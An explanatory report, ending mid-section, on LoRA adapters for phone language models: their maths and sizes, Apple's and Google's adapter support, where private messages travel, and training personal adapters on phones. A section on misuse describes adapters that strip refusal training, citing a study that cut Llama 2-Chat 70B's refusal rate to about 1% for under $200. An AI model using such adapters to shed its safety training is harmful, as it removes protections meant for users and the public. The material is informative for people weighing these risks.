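# On-device personalisation with fine-tuned adapters: privacy benefits and misuse risks

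## What is a fine-tuned adapter?

A fine-tuned adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes the behaviour of one particular AI model. It is stored in a separate file, and software attaches it to the model when someone wants the changed behaviour. On a phone that already holds a large model, an adapter of a few tens of megabytes can give the model a new skill or adapt it to the owner's habits.

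The model is a neural network, a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by large tables of other numbers, called matrices, and passes the result on. The numbers in the matrices are the model's weights. Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, which is small enough for a phone, has about 1.7 billion of them. Training on a vast body of text first sets the weights. Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training on narrower material, such as summaries or film reviews.

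Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, so it produces a second model the same size as the first. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) calculates the storage this would require for GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI with 175 billion weights. One copy takes up 350 GB, and a hundred fine-tuned versions would take up about 35 TB.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps one unchanged copy of the original weights and trains a small add-on for each job. The original is the base model and the add-on is the adapter. In 2021, when LoRA was introduced, "adapter" usually meant an older design that inserts whole new layers into the network. The word now covers both. LoRA has since become one of the most popular methods of its kind, according to the *LoRA* guide from Hugging Face, a company that runs a large public site for sharing models. People use it for image generators as well as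 language models.

### How LoRA changes a layer

Take one matrix W with d rows and k columns. It receives a list x of k numbers and turns it into a list of d numbers, Wx. LoRA adds a second path beside the first, so that the output h becomes

h = Wx + BAx

where A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. The number r is the rank, and it is small. Reading from right to left, A boils the k incoming numbers down to r, and B spreads those r numbers back out to d. Whatever correction the adapter makes to the layer, it has to make through that narrow middle.

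Training changes only A and B, while W stays frozen. Hu and colleagues initialise A with random numbers and B with zeros, so BA starts at zero and the model at first behaves exactly as it did before. They also multiply BAx by a fixed constant, which can be folded into B after training.

Hu and colleagues guessed that the change fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix is simple enough to have a low rank. Mathematics doesn't guarantee this, but their experiments mostly supported it. On GPT-3, whose matrices could have used a rank of up to 12,288, a rank of one or two was enough for the tasks they tried. On GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests, a model with 1.5 billion weights scored an average of 91.1 after full fine-tuning and 91.3 with LoRA, which trained only 4.7 million weights.

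Lowering an adapter's rank hurts its performance more on harder tasks. Fujisawa, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Signs Beat Floats*, trained ordinary LoRA adapters of several ranks for LLaMA-2-7B, an older model from Meta. On school maths problems, the rank-16 adapter got 54.4% right, the rank-4 adapter 48.1% and the rank-2 adapter 43.5%. On summarising articles, cutting the rank from 16 to 2 lowered the score only from 18.9 to 17.9.

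### How big is an adapter?

A matrix with d rows and k columns has dk numbers. Its adapter has rk numbers in A and dr in B, for a total of r(d + k).

Qwen3-1.7B is a convenient example. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 28 layers, each with 16 query heads and 8 key and value heads in its attention step, the part of a layer that relates each word to the words before it. The configuration file from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, gives 128 numbers per head, a width of 2,048, and an inner width of 6,144 for the feed-forward step that follows attention. Each layer has seven matrices to adapt. An adapter with rank 16 on all of them has the following parameter count.

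| Matrix | Size | Weights in the base | Numbers in the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 2,048 × 2,048 | 4,194,304 | 65,536 |
| Key | 1,024 × 2,048 | 2,097,152 | 49,152 |
| Value | 1,024 × 2,048 | 2,097,152 | 49,152 |
| Attention output | 2,048 × 2,048 | 4,194,304 | 65,536 |
| Feed-forward gate | 6,144 × 2,048 | 12,582,912 | 131,072 |
| Feed-forward up | 6,144 × 2,048 | 12,582,912 | 131,072 |
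| Feed-forward down | 2,048 × 6,144 | 12,582,912 | 131,072 |
| One layer | | 50,331,648 | 622,592 |
| All 28 layers | | 1,409,286,144 | 17,432,576 |

The adapter's 17.4 million numbers take up 35 MB at 16 bits (two bytes) each. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to carry a phone's personalisation from one model to the next, gives the same two figures. The base model has about 1.7 billion weights (most of those missing from the table belong to its vocabulary), so the adapter is roughly 1% of its size. The file sizes give the same ratio, since Qwen's download of the pretrained model is 3.45 GB.

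The 1% figure varies with the adapter's rank, r, and the model's width, d. For a square matrix, the adapter's share is 2r/d, which shrinks as models get wider. Hu and colleagues put rank-4 adapters on just two matrices in each layer of GPT-3. The resulting file was, by coincidence, also 35 MB, but this was one ten-thousandth the size of the base model. A hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 then need about 354 GB of storage instead of 35 TB.

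Adapters take less memory to train, as well as less space to store. Training software has to store extra data for every weight it updates, and LoRA updates relatively few. This cut the memory needed to fine-tune GPT-3 from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. Quantisation, storing each number with fewer bits, can make the finished adapter much smaller still.

### Why an adapter needs its base model

The 35 MB file contains only A and B. BAx is a correction to Wx, so the adapter is unusable without W. Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation*, the manual for a common adapter library, therefore warns that anyone loading an adapter must also have the original model. A small configuration file comes with the adapter and identifies the base model. As Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* guide explains, the software looks up the model's name in that file, loads the model and applies the adapter to it. The user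 can later swap in another adapter, or switch off all adapters to return to the plain base model.

An adapter usually works only with the base model it was trained on. Chen and colleagues examined the change from Qwen3-1.7B to its successor, Qwen3.5-2B, which has 24 layers instead of 28 and uses a different kind of attention in three-quarters of them. Many of the old adapter's matrices have no counterpart in the new model.

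In their other case, a refresh of the larger Qwen3-4B changed the weights but not the shape of any matrix, so the old adapters loaded normally. The adapters belonged to 19 people, and each had learned to tag films the way its owner did. After the refresh, their accuracy fell by an average of 7.2 percentage points, and 23% of the previously correct answers changed, because each adapter's A and B had learned to correct the original W. The loss was only partial, so an adapter can keep some of its effect on a model closely related to its base. Vendors do not rely on this, and Apple ties each adapter to a single version of its model.

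A developer can also merge the adapter into the base model, which removes the need for a separate file. The product BA has d rows and k columns, the same shape as W, so the developer can compute W + BA once, store the result in place of W and discard A and B. The merged model works on its own and runs as fast as the base model because there is no second path to compute. It is also as big as the base model, so for Qwen3-1.7B a file of about 3.45 GB replaces the 35 MB adapter file. No separate adapter remains for anyone to inspect or remove, although a developer who kept A and B can subtract BA to recover W.

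On a phone, there is good reason to keep the adapter separate rather than merge it into the base model. Phone models are normally quantised, and Fujisawa and colleagues point out that merging into a quantised base means either restoring the weights to full precision or quantising the whole model again for each task. Merging also prevents quick swapping between adapters. However, a separate adapter makes the model slower. In Fujisawa and colleagues' test on a data-centre chip, processing a 56-token prompt took 19.3 milliseconds with the base model alone and 33.5 milliseconds with a rank-16 adapter attached.

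### Task adapters and personal adapters

A vendor or app developer trains a task adapter on a server for one job and sends the same file to many devices. *Data-driven Clustering and Merging of Adapters for On-device Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models of 1 to 5 billion weights are weak at jobs they weren't specifically trained for, so developers equip them with several adapters, though phone storage limits how many. Apple's technical report on its Apple Intelligence models (2025) describes features that run as adapters on a phone model of about 3 billion weights. Apple also gives outside developers a toolkit for training their own rank-32 adapters.

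A personal adapter is trained on one user's data. Chen and colleagues describe one that begins as a task adapter. The vendor trains it on public examples to tag films, and the phone then continues the training on films its owner has tagged. The 19 people in their test had each tagged between 92 and 251 films, choosing from 15 tags.

That modest history made a large difference. When the researchers moved these users to Qwen3.5-2B with only the vendor's new task adapter, accuracy fell 15.4 points below that of the old personal model, and 18 of the 19 users were worse off. Retraining on the users' own labels with the same new base brought accuracy to 2.4 points above the old level, so the new base did not cause the drop. The users had lost the part of the adapter that came from them, which is also the part that makes a personal adapter sensitive in a way that a task adapter is not.

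### Refusal training and external filters

Developers mainly use refusal training and external filters to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Refusal training changes the model's weights so that the model itself declines many of these requests. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) describes the usual method, in which people or another AI model separate safe outputs from unsafe ones and reinforcement learning then pushes the model towards the safe kind. An external filter is separate software that checks the model's inputs or outputs and blocks what it recognises as harmful.

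Apple trains its base model for safety and adds safety examples to the training data of individual feature adapters. It also runs separate guardrail models that intercept harmful prompts. When apps use the phone's model through Apple's developer framework, guardrails apply to both input and output.

The effect of refusal training is stored entirely in the values of W. Attaching an adapter leaves those stored values unchanged, but the layer now computes with W + BA, so a refusal that depended on W alone may no longer happen. An adapter can also make a model more careful, which is the purpose of Apple's safety examples. An adapter on the main model cannot change the filter, because the filter is not part of W + BA. But a filter only works if someone runs it, and a person who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can obtain and change, can leave the filter out.

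### Two claims about adapters

Fujisawa and colleagues developed a way to compress adapters more than tenfold. In a short note on its likely effects, they name a benefit and a danger, each of which rests on a common claim about adapters in general.

Adapters benefit privacy because a phone with the right one can do the job locally, so its owner need not upload private data to the cloud. *Onboard Optimization and Learning* (2025), a survey of learning on small devices, makes the general claim that training an adapter on the device protects privacy because the raw data never leaves. That data is whatever the user types or shows to the model and, with a personal adapter, the training records too. The claim covers only where raw data travels, not what someone could learn from the adapter file. Chen and colleagues concede that a personal adapter retains information learned from its owner's labels.

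The small size of adapters makes harmful versions of a model easier to distribute. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues showed that an adapter can strip out refusal training. Using a single GPU and less than $200, they reduced the refusal rate of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B to about 1% on two sets of harmful requests. They also noted that people can download such small files and add them to a model much like plug-ins. Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that their compression method would work equally well on an adapter made to cause harm, and recommend using the method together with the base model's own guardrails. *SineLoRAΔ* (2025), which covers another compression method, raises the separate concern that the small distortions compression introduces might themselves disrupt a model's safeguards.

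A 35 MB adapter for Qwen3-1.7B is much smaller than the merged model, which is about 3.45 GB. The smaller file helps only recipients who already have the base model, and the difference matters only if a few gigabytes would have been an obstacle to sharing. These file sizes don't measure how harmful adapters actually spread.

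## Which phones run adapters, and what still goes to a server?

An adapter on a phone keeps a message private only if the phone also generates the reply. Apple and Google have both run adapters on their phones' built-in models, and both let apps easily send a request to a server instead. In 2026 both companies still used their own adapters, but outside developers who wanted to change a phone model's weights mostly had to ship a whole model.

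### Apple's own features

Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features in Apple's phones, tablets and computers, has used adapters from the start. In its 2024 paper on the underlying models, Apple listed the tasks it had fine-tuned them for, including refining text, summarising notifications and taking actions inside apps. Apple ran a smaller model on the device and a larger one on its servers.

In June 2026 Apple announced two new on-device models. One has about 3 billion weights, like its predecessor. The other has 20 billion, too many for a phone's working memory, so the phone keeps them in flash storage and loads only the 1 to 4 billion needed for each request. Apple reserves the larger model for devices with its most capable chips.

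### The 2025 toolkit for developers

Apple released its adapter toolkit for outside developers in 2025. According to Apple's download page, *Foundation Models adapter training*, the toolkit contains training code and a copy of the model's files for one version of the system. The developer collects pairs of prompts and good responses, 100 to 1,000 for a basic task and over 5,000 for a complex one. Training runs on a Mac with at least 32 GB of memory or a Linux machine with GPUs. The developer then tests the adapter, including for safety, and exports it as a package that an app can load.

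Each adapter takes up about 160 MB, or about a fifth of the size of the base model. The share is typically 1% when the files are uncompressed, but Apple compresses its phone model to around two bits per weight, so the model's three billion weights take up roughly 750 MB. Apple told developers to keep adapters out of the app and put them on a server, so each phone could download the one it needed.

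*Foundation Models Custom Adapters*, Crosley's guide for app developers, quotes Apple's documentation as it stood in May 2026, which warned that an adapter "isn't recommended for most apps". Apple told developers to try better prompts first, or tool calling, in which the model fetches information through other software. One reason Apple accepted for training an adapter was to move a job from a fine-tuned model on a server to the phone. Apple presented this as a way to cut costs, but it is also where an adapter most improves privacy, because prompts no longer have to go to the server.

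To publish an app that loaded an adapter, the developer account's holder had to ask Apple for an entitlement, a permission attached to the app. Any member of Apple's developer programme who accepted the toolkit's terms could train an adapter and test it locally without an entitlement.

Each exported adapter package carried a signature identifying its base model, and the phone loaded the adapter only if this matched the installed model's signature. A developer with users on several versions of the system needed an adapter for each toolkit version. *Adapter Problem*, a post on Apple's developer forum, describes an adapter that worked from a local file but produced a "compatible adapter not found" error when a phone tried to download it through Apple's test service. The signature check tested only compatibility, so an adapter trained on harmful data could pass it.

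Apple's guardrails applied to adapted models too. Crosley shows that the command for loading a model with an adapter also took a guardrail setting. *foundation-models 0.9.0*, a package that lets programs written in Rust use Apple's framework, lists two settings, the default and a looser one for transforming existing content. Neither turns the guardrails off. Summarising a message counts as transforming existing content, since the model has to work with whatever the sender wrote.

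Apple applies the looser setting only to plain text. In *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, a developer reports that a request for structured data about Judd Trump, a snooker player, triggered the guardrails even with that setting on.

### Apple's withdrawal in 2026

In June 2026 a developer asked on Apple's forum whether a toolkit was coming for OS 27, the next generation of Apple's operating systems. The reply in *Adapter Training Toolkit* was "Sorry, we're no longer supporting adapters as of OS 27." Apple has since noted on the toolkit's page that version 26.0.0 is the last release and does not work with OS 27 or later.

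The question was about developers' own LoRA adapters, and the toolkit served only those. Apple has not given up the technique. Its June 2026 announcement describes "specialized adapters" for several image-editing features, including one that reframes photographs, but those adapters belong to a model on Apple's servers. Apple's *SystemLanguageModel*, the reference page for the phone model, still lists a specialised version for tagging content, but no command for loading a developer's adapter. The page does not explain how Apple specialises the model. The withdrawal covers developers' adapters, but it remains unclear whether Apple's own text features on OS 27 phones still use adapters.

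Apple gave no reason in its short reply. Maintenance is a plausible reason, because each change to the base model can force developers to retrain their adapters. Chen and colleagues count at least three changes to Apple's on-device model between mid-2025 and June 2026. A second on-device model, which loads different weights for different prompts, would have added to the work.

Apple named no direct replacement, but developers can still get specialised behaviour in OS 27 in other ways. They can write new prompts for the improved phone model, or supply a complete model of their own through Core AI, a new framework that Apple's *What's new in iOS 27* recommends for running such models on the device. Supplying a complete model keeps the work on the phone but requires a download much larger than 160 MB. Developers can also use a server, either Apple's or another company's, which avoids the download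 but requires the prompt to leave the phone.

### Android's shared model

A system service called AICore manages Gemini Nano, Android's built-in model. Apps send prompts to AICore and receive responses, so many apps can share one copy of the model. *Gemini Nano on Android* (Muntenescu and Gaymond, 2026), a talk by two members of Google's Android staff, gives the size of the models Google ships as about 3 to 4 GB. Few people would accept a download that large for every app.

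By April 2026 Gemini Nano was available on over 140 million devices, according to the Android Developers Blog (2026). These are mostly recent, expensive phones, because the models need a lot of memory. According to *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a high-end phone has 12 to 16 GB of working memory for everything it does, and the weights of a typical on-device language model take up 3.2 GB of that even at four bits each.

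According to *Gemini Nano*, Google's main page on the model for developers, the AICore service runs safety checks on the input, applies the feature's configuration, and runs the model's weights with any LoRA adapters. It then checks the output before the app receives it.

Google trains adapters for its own ready-made features, which include summarising, proofreading and rewriting. According to *The latest Gemini Nano with on-device ML Kit GenAI APIs* (Chang, Huang and Yan, 2025), Google tests each feature in each language using human raters, statistical measures and other language models, and trains an adapter for the feature if the results fall short. This is meant to keep quality steady across versions of Gemini Nano. An app with a "summarise" button may therefore be using a Google adapter that its developer has never handled.

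It is less clear whether outside developers can supply their own adapters on Android than on Apple's phones. In 2024 Google told developers on a web page that they could "provide a LoRA fine-tuning block" for Gemini Nano, but the 2026 version of the page no longer includes this. Shi (2026), in *Top AI on Android updates for building intelligent experiences from Google I/O*, instead points developers with unusual needs to LiteRT-LM, Google's software for running their own models. In September 2026, Augenstein and colleagues at Google still described LoRA as the supported way to adapt AICore's model. The most likely explanation is that AICore still runs adapters and that Google supplies them.

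### Apps that bring their own model

A developer who can't attach an adapter to the phone's built-in model can merge one into an open-weight model and ship the result. *Running golf swing analysis on an Android device* (O'Reilly, 2026) describes a golf-swing coaching app that does this. The app used to upload every video to Gemini, Google's cloud model. Its developers fine-tuned Gemma 4 E4B, an open-weight model from Google, to imitate Gemini's advice.

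They first sent clips to Gemini and saved its critiques as training examples. They then trained a rank-8 adapter on a laptop, using four frames from each clip because more would not fit in memory. The adapter had about 4.5 million parameters, or 0.057% of the model's total. Finally, they merged the adapter into the model and converted the result for LiteRT-LM.

At 16 bits per number, that adapter would take up about 9 MB. The merged model has nearly 8 billion weights, which take up about 4 GB even at four bits each. Firebase's *Configuration options for hybrid experiences in Android apps* confirms that Google built the larger version of its next phone model, Gemini Nano 4, on the same Gemma 4 E4B. A phone could thus store two models built on Gemma 4 E4B, because the app cannot attach its 9 MB adapter to the system's copy.

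The golf app can analyse swings locally on Android, but this is optional. On other platforms, the analysis runs in the cloud. An app with its own model bypasses AICore and its safety checks, so any external filter is up to the developer.

### One private message, answered on the phone

Suppose someone taps a button to summarise a friend's message about a medical appointment. If the app uses Apple's on-device model, AICore or its own on-device model, software on the phone writes the summary. Neither the message nor the summary has to pass through a server, and the feature can work offline.

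Google's AICore handles each request separately and keeps no record of the input or output afterwards. It has no direct internet access, so its downloads go through Private Compute Services, a separate program whose source code is public.

These protections don't cover what the app itself does. The app has both the message and the summary, and according to the write-up of Muntenescu and Gaymond's talk, AICore does not prevent an app from storing them. An app could also upload them, or send its developer a report each time someone taps the button. Google's promise covers the content of requests but not other records. For example, AICore can calculate how much battery each app's requests have used.

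Downloading an adapter also reveals some information to whoever hosts it. Under Apple's 2025 programme, either Apple or the developer hosted the file, and the phone requested the version that matched its base model. The host could therefore tell which app's adapter a device at a certain internet address was requesting, and roughly which system version it ran, but the download did not involve the message itself. This information reveals little if the app is a summarising tool. It would be more sensitive for an app about addiction or debt, although downloading the app already reveals as much.

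### When the request goes to a server

Models that run on phones are small and cannot handle some requests. Apple's *Foundation Models updates* records that in early 2026 Apple's phone model could take in 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. That is enough for one long message but not for months of a group chat. The server model that Apple opened to developers in June 2026 accepts 32,000 tokens and can reason at length before it answers.

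That model runs on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system for AI requests. The message has to leave the phone because the server must process it to summarise it. Apple promises that the system never stores user data or shares it with anyone, including Apple. In *What's new in the Foundation Models framework*, a presentation, Apple engineers Hornberger and Li (2026) add that independent researchers can verify this. Apple says the same guarantees apply to its most capable server model, which runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres. This protection is considerably stronger than an ordinary cloud service gives, but users still have to rely on the design of a remote computer, which they don't when the message stays on the phone.

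Small developers have little financial reason to choose the on-device model over the server model. Apple charges no usage fee for the server model to members of its small-business programme with fewer than 2 million first-time downloads. Each user has a daily limit, which rises with a paid iCloud+ subscription, so some part of the system has to count requests.

A conversation can also move from phone to server partway through. Hornberger and Li demonstrate a crafts app in which the phone model analyses photographs, then the server model receives the full context of that analysis and suggests projects. In a messaging app built the same way, the phone might summarise a friend's message and the server then draft a reply. The second step could send the message to the server even though the first had kept it on the phone. Hornberger and Li advise developers to consider "privacy boundaries" when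 they use this feature.

Apple's framework now also accepts models from other companies. Anthropic offers a package for its Claude models. According to the description quoted in Tsai (2026), requests go straight from the app to Anthropic, and Apple does not see them. Private Cloud Compute's guarantees don't apply to these requests. What happens to the message depends on Anthropic's terms and on the app.

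On Android, Google's Firebase service offers developers four modes: phone only, cloud only, phone first with the cloud as a fallback, and cloud first with the phone as a fallback. In the phone-first mode, a request goes to a cloud Gemini model if Gemini Nano is not available on the device, according to Google's *Experimental hybrid inference and new Gemini models for Android*. The same feature in the same app could therefore process one person's message on the phone and send another's to Google. The phone-only mode prevents this, but people without a suitable phone lose the feature.

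A task adapter shipped to phones protects the privacy of a prompt only when the phone itself answers it, and users can't easily tell when it does. At Muntenescu and Gaymond's talk, an audience member asked whether the assistant on an older Asus phone got the temperature from the phone or from a server. Muntenescu could only say that she expected it was a server.

The table shows what happens to the friend's message in each design. The companies' promises mostly cover the content of requests, so the entries on download and usage records are partly inferences from how each system works.

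| Design | Message and summary | Record of a download | Usage records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's phone model | Stay on the phone | Apple supplies the model with the system | The app can keep or send its own |
| Apple's phone model with a developer's adapter (OS 26 only) | Stay on the phone | Apple or the developer receives a request for the adapter | The app can keep or send its own |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Pass through the server, which Apple says stores neither | No adapter to download | A count for the daily limit, plus the app's own |
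| Another company's server, through Apple's framework | Pass through that company's server, but not Apple's | No adapter to download | The company meters use for billing, and the app can keep its own |
| Android's AICore | Stay on the phone, and AICore keeps no copy | Google supplies the files through Private Compute Services | Battery use by app, plus the app's own |
| Firebase, preferring the phone | Stay on the phone if it has Gemini Nano, and otherwise pass through Google's cloud | As for AICore when the phone answers | Google can meter cloud requests, and the app can keep its own |
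| An app with its own model | Stay on the phone unless the app falls back to a server | The model's host receives a request for the whole model | The developer decides |

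## How can a phone adapt a model to its owner?

The task adapters that vendors ship are the same on every phone. To adapt a model to one person, the phone needs some of that person's records. It can put a few of them in each prompt, train a personal adapter on them, or feed them to a second network that produces an adapter in a single pass. All three methods can run entirely on the phone, so they differ mainly in the computing resources they need and how well they work.

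Much of the research uses LaMP, a public benchmark that contains many individuals' past records. The film-tagging test comes from it. In this test, a model must predict which tag, such as "dark comedy" or "dystopia", a particular person gave a film. Tags are a matter of taste, so a model that has seen none of the person's choices does badly.

### Putting examples in the prompt

The phone keeps a list of films its owner has tagged. When a new film comes up, software finds the most similar films on the list, usually by looking for shared words, and pastes them and their tags into the prompt. The model's weights don't change, and a film tagged a minute ago can serve as an example.

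In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026) tested SmolLM3-3B, an open-weight model with 3 billion parameters. Including four past films in the prompt raised its accuracy at film tagging from 13.6% to 27.8%.

The drawback of putting examples in the prompt is that the model has to process them again for every request. In their prompting experiments, Augenstein and colleagues allowed up to 3,200 tokens of examples, enough to fill most of the 4,096 tokens that Apple's phone model could take in early 2026.

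Small models are also bad at using examples unless they are trained to. Augenstein and colleagues asked Gemma 1 2B, an older open-weight model from Google, to write product reviews as particular Amazon customers would. They scored each review from 0 to 100 with ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the customer's real review. Adding the customer's earlier reviews to the prompt lowered the score from 22.1 to 10.7. Examples helped only after the researchers trained an adapter on prompts that contained them.

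### Training a personal adapter on the phone

Training on the owner's records normally builds on a vendor's task adapter. In the forward pass, the model reads a film's description and gives a probability to each possible answer. In the backward pass, the software compares these probabilities with the owner's tag and works back through the layers to find how each number in A and B should change to make that tag more likely. It then adjusts A and B slightly and moves on to the next film, usually going through the whole history several times.

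Although W stays frozen, the forward and backward passes still go through it. Geyko and colleagues found that the adapter's own arithmetic accounted for at most 7% of each training step, and the base model for nearly all the rest. So training an adapter with 1% of the base model's weights takes far more than 1% of the work of training the whole model.

Memory looks like an even bigger obstacle. *MobileFineTuner* (2025), which describes software for training models on phones, gives a rule of thumb of 16 GB of memory per billion weights for training at 16 bits. A model with 3 billion weights would need 48 GB, and typical phones in 2025 had 4 to 16 GB. Geyko and colleagues needed only 4.1 GB, by storing the base model at four bits per weight, training only an adapter, and using gradient checkpointing, which discards most of the forward pass's intermediate results and recomputes them during the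 backward pass.

Researchers ran the training on an iPhone 17 Pro. Training on a history of 405 product reviews took 1.74 hours and used 47% of a full charge. A history of 550 reviews used 80% of a charge, and when the researchers started that run with the battery at 85%, the phone shut down 60 steps before the end. With 987 reviews, a full battery lasted a little over half the run.

Heat roughly halved the training speed, with most of the slowdown coming within minutes. Pausing to let the phone cool made the whole run take longer. The app also had to stay open with the screen on, because iOS stopped it from using the graphics chip in the background.

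Training is much faster when the owner has a short history. Geyko and colleagues also trained film-tagging adapters for 100 people, who had a median of 36 records each, and the median training time was three minutes. The adapters trained on the phone were right 48.6% of the time, almost as often as those trained on a server (48.8%).

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs*, used a different part of the phone, the NPU, which is a chip designed for running neural networks. Its software normally supports only the forward pass, so they added the calculation that the backward pass needs and left the adapter's own arithmetic to the phone's main processor. On two OnePlus phones, a nightly update of Qwen3.5-4B with 1.48 million tokens of training text took 7.8 to 9 hours.

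Those phones had external coolers. Without one, the software had to keep pausing and averaged 27 tokens per second. The full update would take about 15 hours at that speed. It would also need more than three full charges at the energy use Zheng and colleagues measured, so the phone would have to be plugged in.

### Generating an adapter with a hypernetwork

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network. In September 2026, Augenstein and colleagues at Google described one that takes a few examples of a person's writing and produces the A and B matrices of a personal adapter. Their method has three phases, and only the first involves training.

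The first phase happens once, off the device, using many people's data. The software splits each person's examples into two groups. The hypernetwork turns the first group into an adapter, and the base model, with that adapter attached, predicts the text in the second group. The software then works back from the errors through both networks and adjusts the hypernetwork. The researchers also trained the hypernetwork to imitate a model that had the person's examples in its prompt, which improved the results considerably.

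The second phase happens on the phone, once per person. To save space, the hypernetwork reuses the base model already on the phone. A small extra adapter turns that model into an encoder, which condenses the owner's examples into a single list of numbers. A separate small network then converts the list into each A or B matrix. Each network first reduces the list to 16 numbers, which roughly set how much each of 16 matrices learned in the first phase contributes to the result.

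Generating an adapter with a hypernetwork takes only forward passes, which the phone already performs whenever it answers a prompt. For Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with 1 billion weights, the hypernetwork adds 14.1 million weights and produces a rank-4 adapter with 630,272 weights. The phone can delete the hypernetwork once it has the adapter.

In the third phase, the phone attaches the adapter and answers requests as usual, with no examples taking up space in the prompt.

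Augenstein and colleagues tested the method on three writing tasks, using different people for training and testing. Each test person supplied eight examples. The table gives the ROUGE-1 scores for Gemma 3 1B with rank-32 adapters.

| Method | Amazon reviews | Reddit posts | Titles of academic papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter shared by everyone | 33.4 | 26.9 | 41.9 |
| Shared adapter, with examples in the prompt | 33.8 | 26.7 | 41.7 |
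| Adapter trained on each person's examples | 33.5 | 26.9 | 41.9 |
| Adapter from the hypernetwork | 34.8 | 28.2 | 42.3 |
| People for whom the hypernetwork beat the shared adapter | 87% | 83% | 53% |

The hypernetwork did best on all three tasks, but by small margins, and on paper titles it helped barely half the people. The gains seem to depend on using each person's own data, because the score fell to 33.1, below the shared adapter's, when each Amazon customer got an adapter made from someone else's reviews.

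The comparison puts ordinary training at a disadvantage, because it got only two updates from the eight examples. Augenstein and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that phone apps usually have few examples. Their results therefore don't show which method is better for someone with hundreds of records.

The first phase also needs data from many other people. The experiments used public records from 9,682 to 14,745 people per task. For a real product, Augenstein and colleagues recommend training on data from actual users, because the hypernetwork relies on each new person resembling some of the people it was trained on. Someone with unusual habits would get a poor adapter, and they expect only gradient training would help such a person much. The owner's examples stay on the phone, but the other users' data would go to secure hardware on a server.

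Other hypernetworks take different inputs. The one in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) takes a written profile that combines a summary of the person's history with the records most relevant to the current request. *WASP* (2026) processes the history itself, token by token, rather than a summary, to preserve subtler signs of the person's preferences.

*PRISP* (Park, Kim and Moon, 2026) combines a hypernetwork with a little gradient training. The hypernetwork takes a short description of the task, such as "Generate a headline for an article", and produces a starting adapter BA. A small square matrix C is then inserted between B and A, so the correction to each layer becomes BCA. C starts as the identity matrix, so the correction initially still equals BA. Training adjusts B and C in a single pass over the person's ten most recent records, while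 A stays frozen.

On six LaMP tasks with Qwen3-0.6B, this method scored an average of 0.378 out of 1. The best competing method scored 0.355, even though it also had 50 examples from other people. On film tagging, accuracy was 42.8% with this method and 37.3% with the competing one. The extra matrix, C, seems to matter a good deal there, since accuracy in a separate test without examples in the prompt was 41.2% with C and 26.7% without it.

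Park and colleagues describe their method as free of privacy issues by design, because it uses no other user's records or adapters. It protects other people better than Google's hypernetwork does, but it does not protect the owner, since the finished adapter still contains information from the owner's ten records.

### Is training on a phone feasible?

Augenstein and colleagues call gradient training on a phone "computationally prohibitive", mainly because of memory. Vendors choose models that only just fit in a high-end phone's memory during normal use, and training needs more. In October and November 2026, however, three papers reported complete training runs on phones, with models of up to 4 billion weights. The models in Google's own experiments had 1 and 2 billion.

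In *Heirloom*, one of the three studies, Chen and colleagues retrained a personal adapter for Qwen3.5-4B on a OnePlus 15 in 38 minutes, using 20% of the battery. The studies' times are not directly comparable because their models, tasks and hardware differ so much.

| Study | Model | Personal data | Hardware | Time and battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augenstein and colleagues | Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 1 2B | 8 pieces of writing | Server accelerators | No phone measurement |
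| Park and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B | 10 records from each of six tasks | A100 data-centre chips | No phone measurement |
| Geyko and colleagues | SmolLM3-3B | 405 product reviews | iPhone 17 Pro | 1.74 hours, 47% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | 1.48 million tokens in total | OnePlus 13T and 15, with coolers | 7.8 to 9 hours |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | 83 film descriptions | OnePlus 15, with a fan | 38 minutes, 20% |

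Chen and colleagues used Zheng and colleagues' training software, and the gap between 38 minutes and eight hours comes mostly from the amount of text. Counting repeats, the shorter run processed roughly 93,000 tokens and the longer one 1.48 million. The fan explains little of the gap, since training took only 9% longer without one, although the NPU reached 77.5 °C instead of 58.1 °C.

These measurements show that "prohibitive" is too strong a word for recent high-end phones and histories of up to a few hundred records. The gradient training that Augenstein and colleagues ran for comparison used at most about 12,000 tokens per person. An iPhone 17 Pro would process that many tokens in a little over two minutes at the speed Geyko and colleagues measured with a larger model. The ten records in *PRISP* should also take only minutes.

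The memory objection does hold for larger models. When Geyko and colleagues tried to train Qwen3-8B on texts of 512 tokens, iOS shut the app down. The app could train on texts of 256 tokens, but only 0.3% of the records were that short. The phones in all three papers also had at least 12 GB of memory, which is more than many phones have.

The hypernetwork should still need much less computation per person than training, because it processes the examples only once. But Augenstein and colleagues ran their experiments on clusters of 32 to 128 accelerators, so the hypernetwork's running time and battery use on a phone remain unmeasured.

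### When the base model changes

When a vendor replaces the base model, it can retrain its own task adapters on a server, but it doesn't have the data to retrain a personal adapter. The 38-minute run was one way to solve this. Chen and colleagues tested it on three upgrades: Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B, Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B, and Microsoft's small model Phi-3.5-mini to its successor, Phi-4-mini.

Reverting to the vendor's new task adapter is the simplest option, but it lowered the 19 film taggers' accuracy by an average of 12 to 15 percentage points across the three upgrades.

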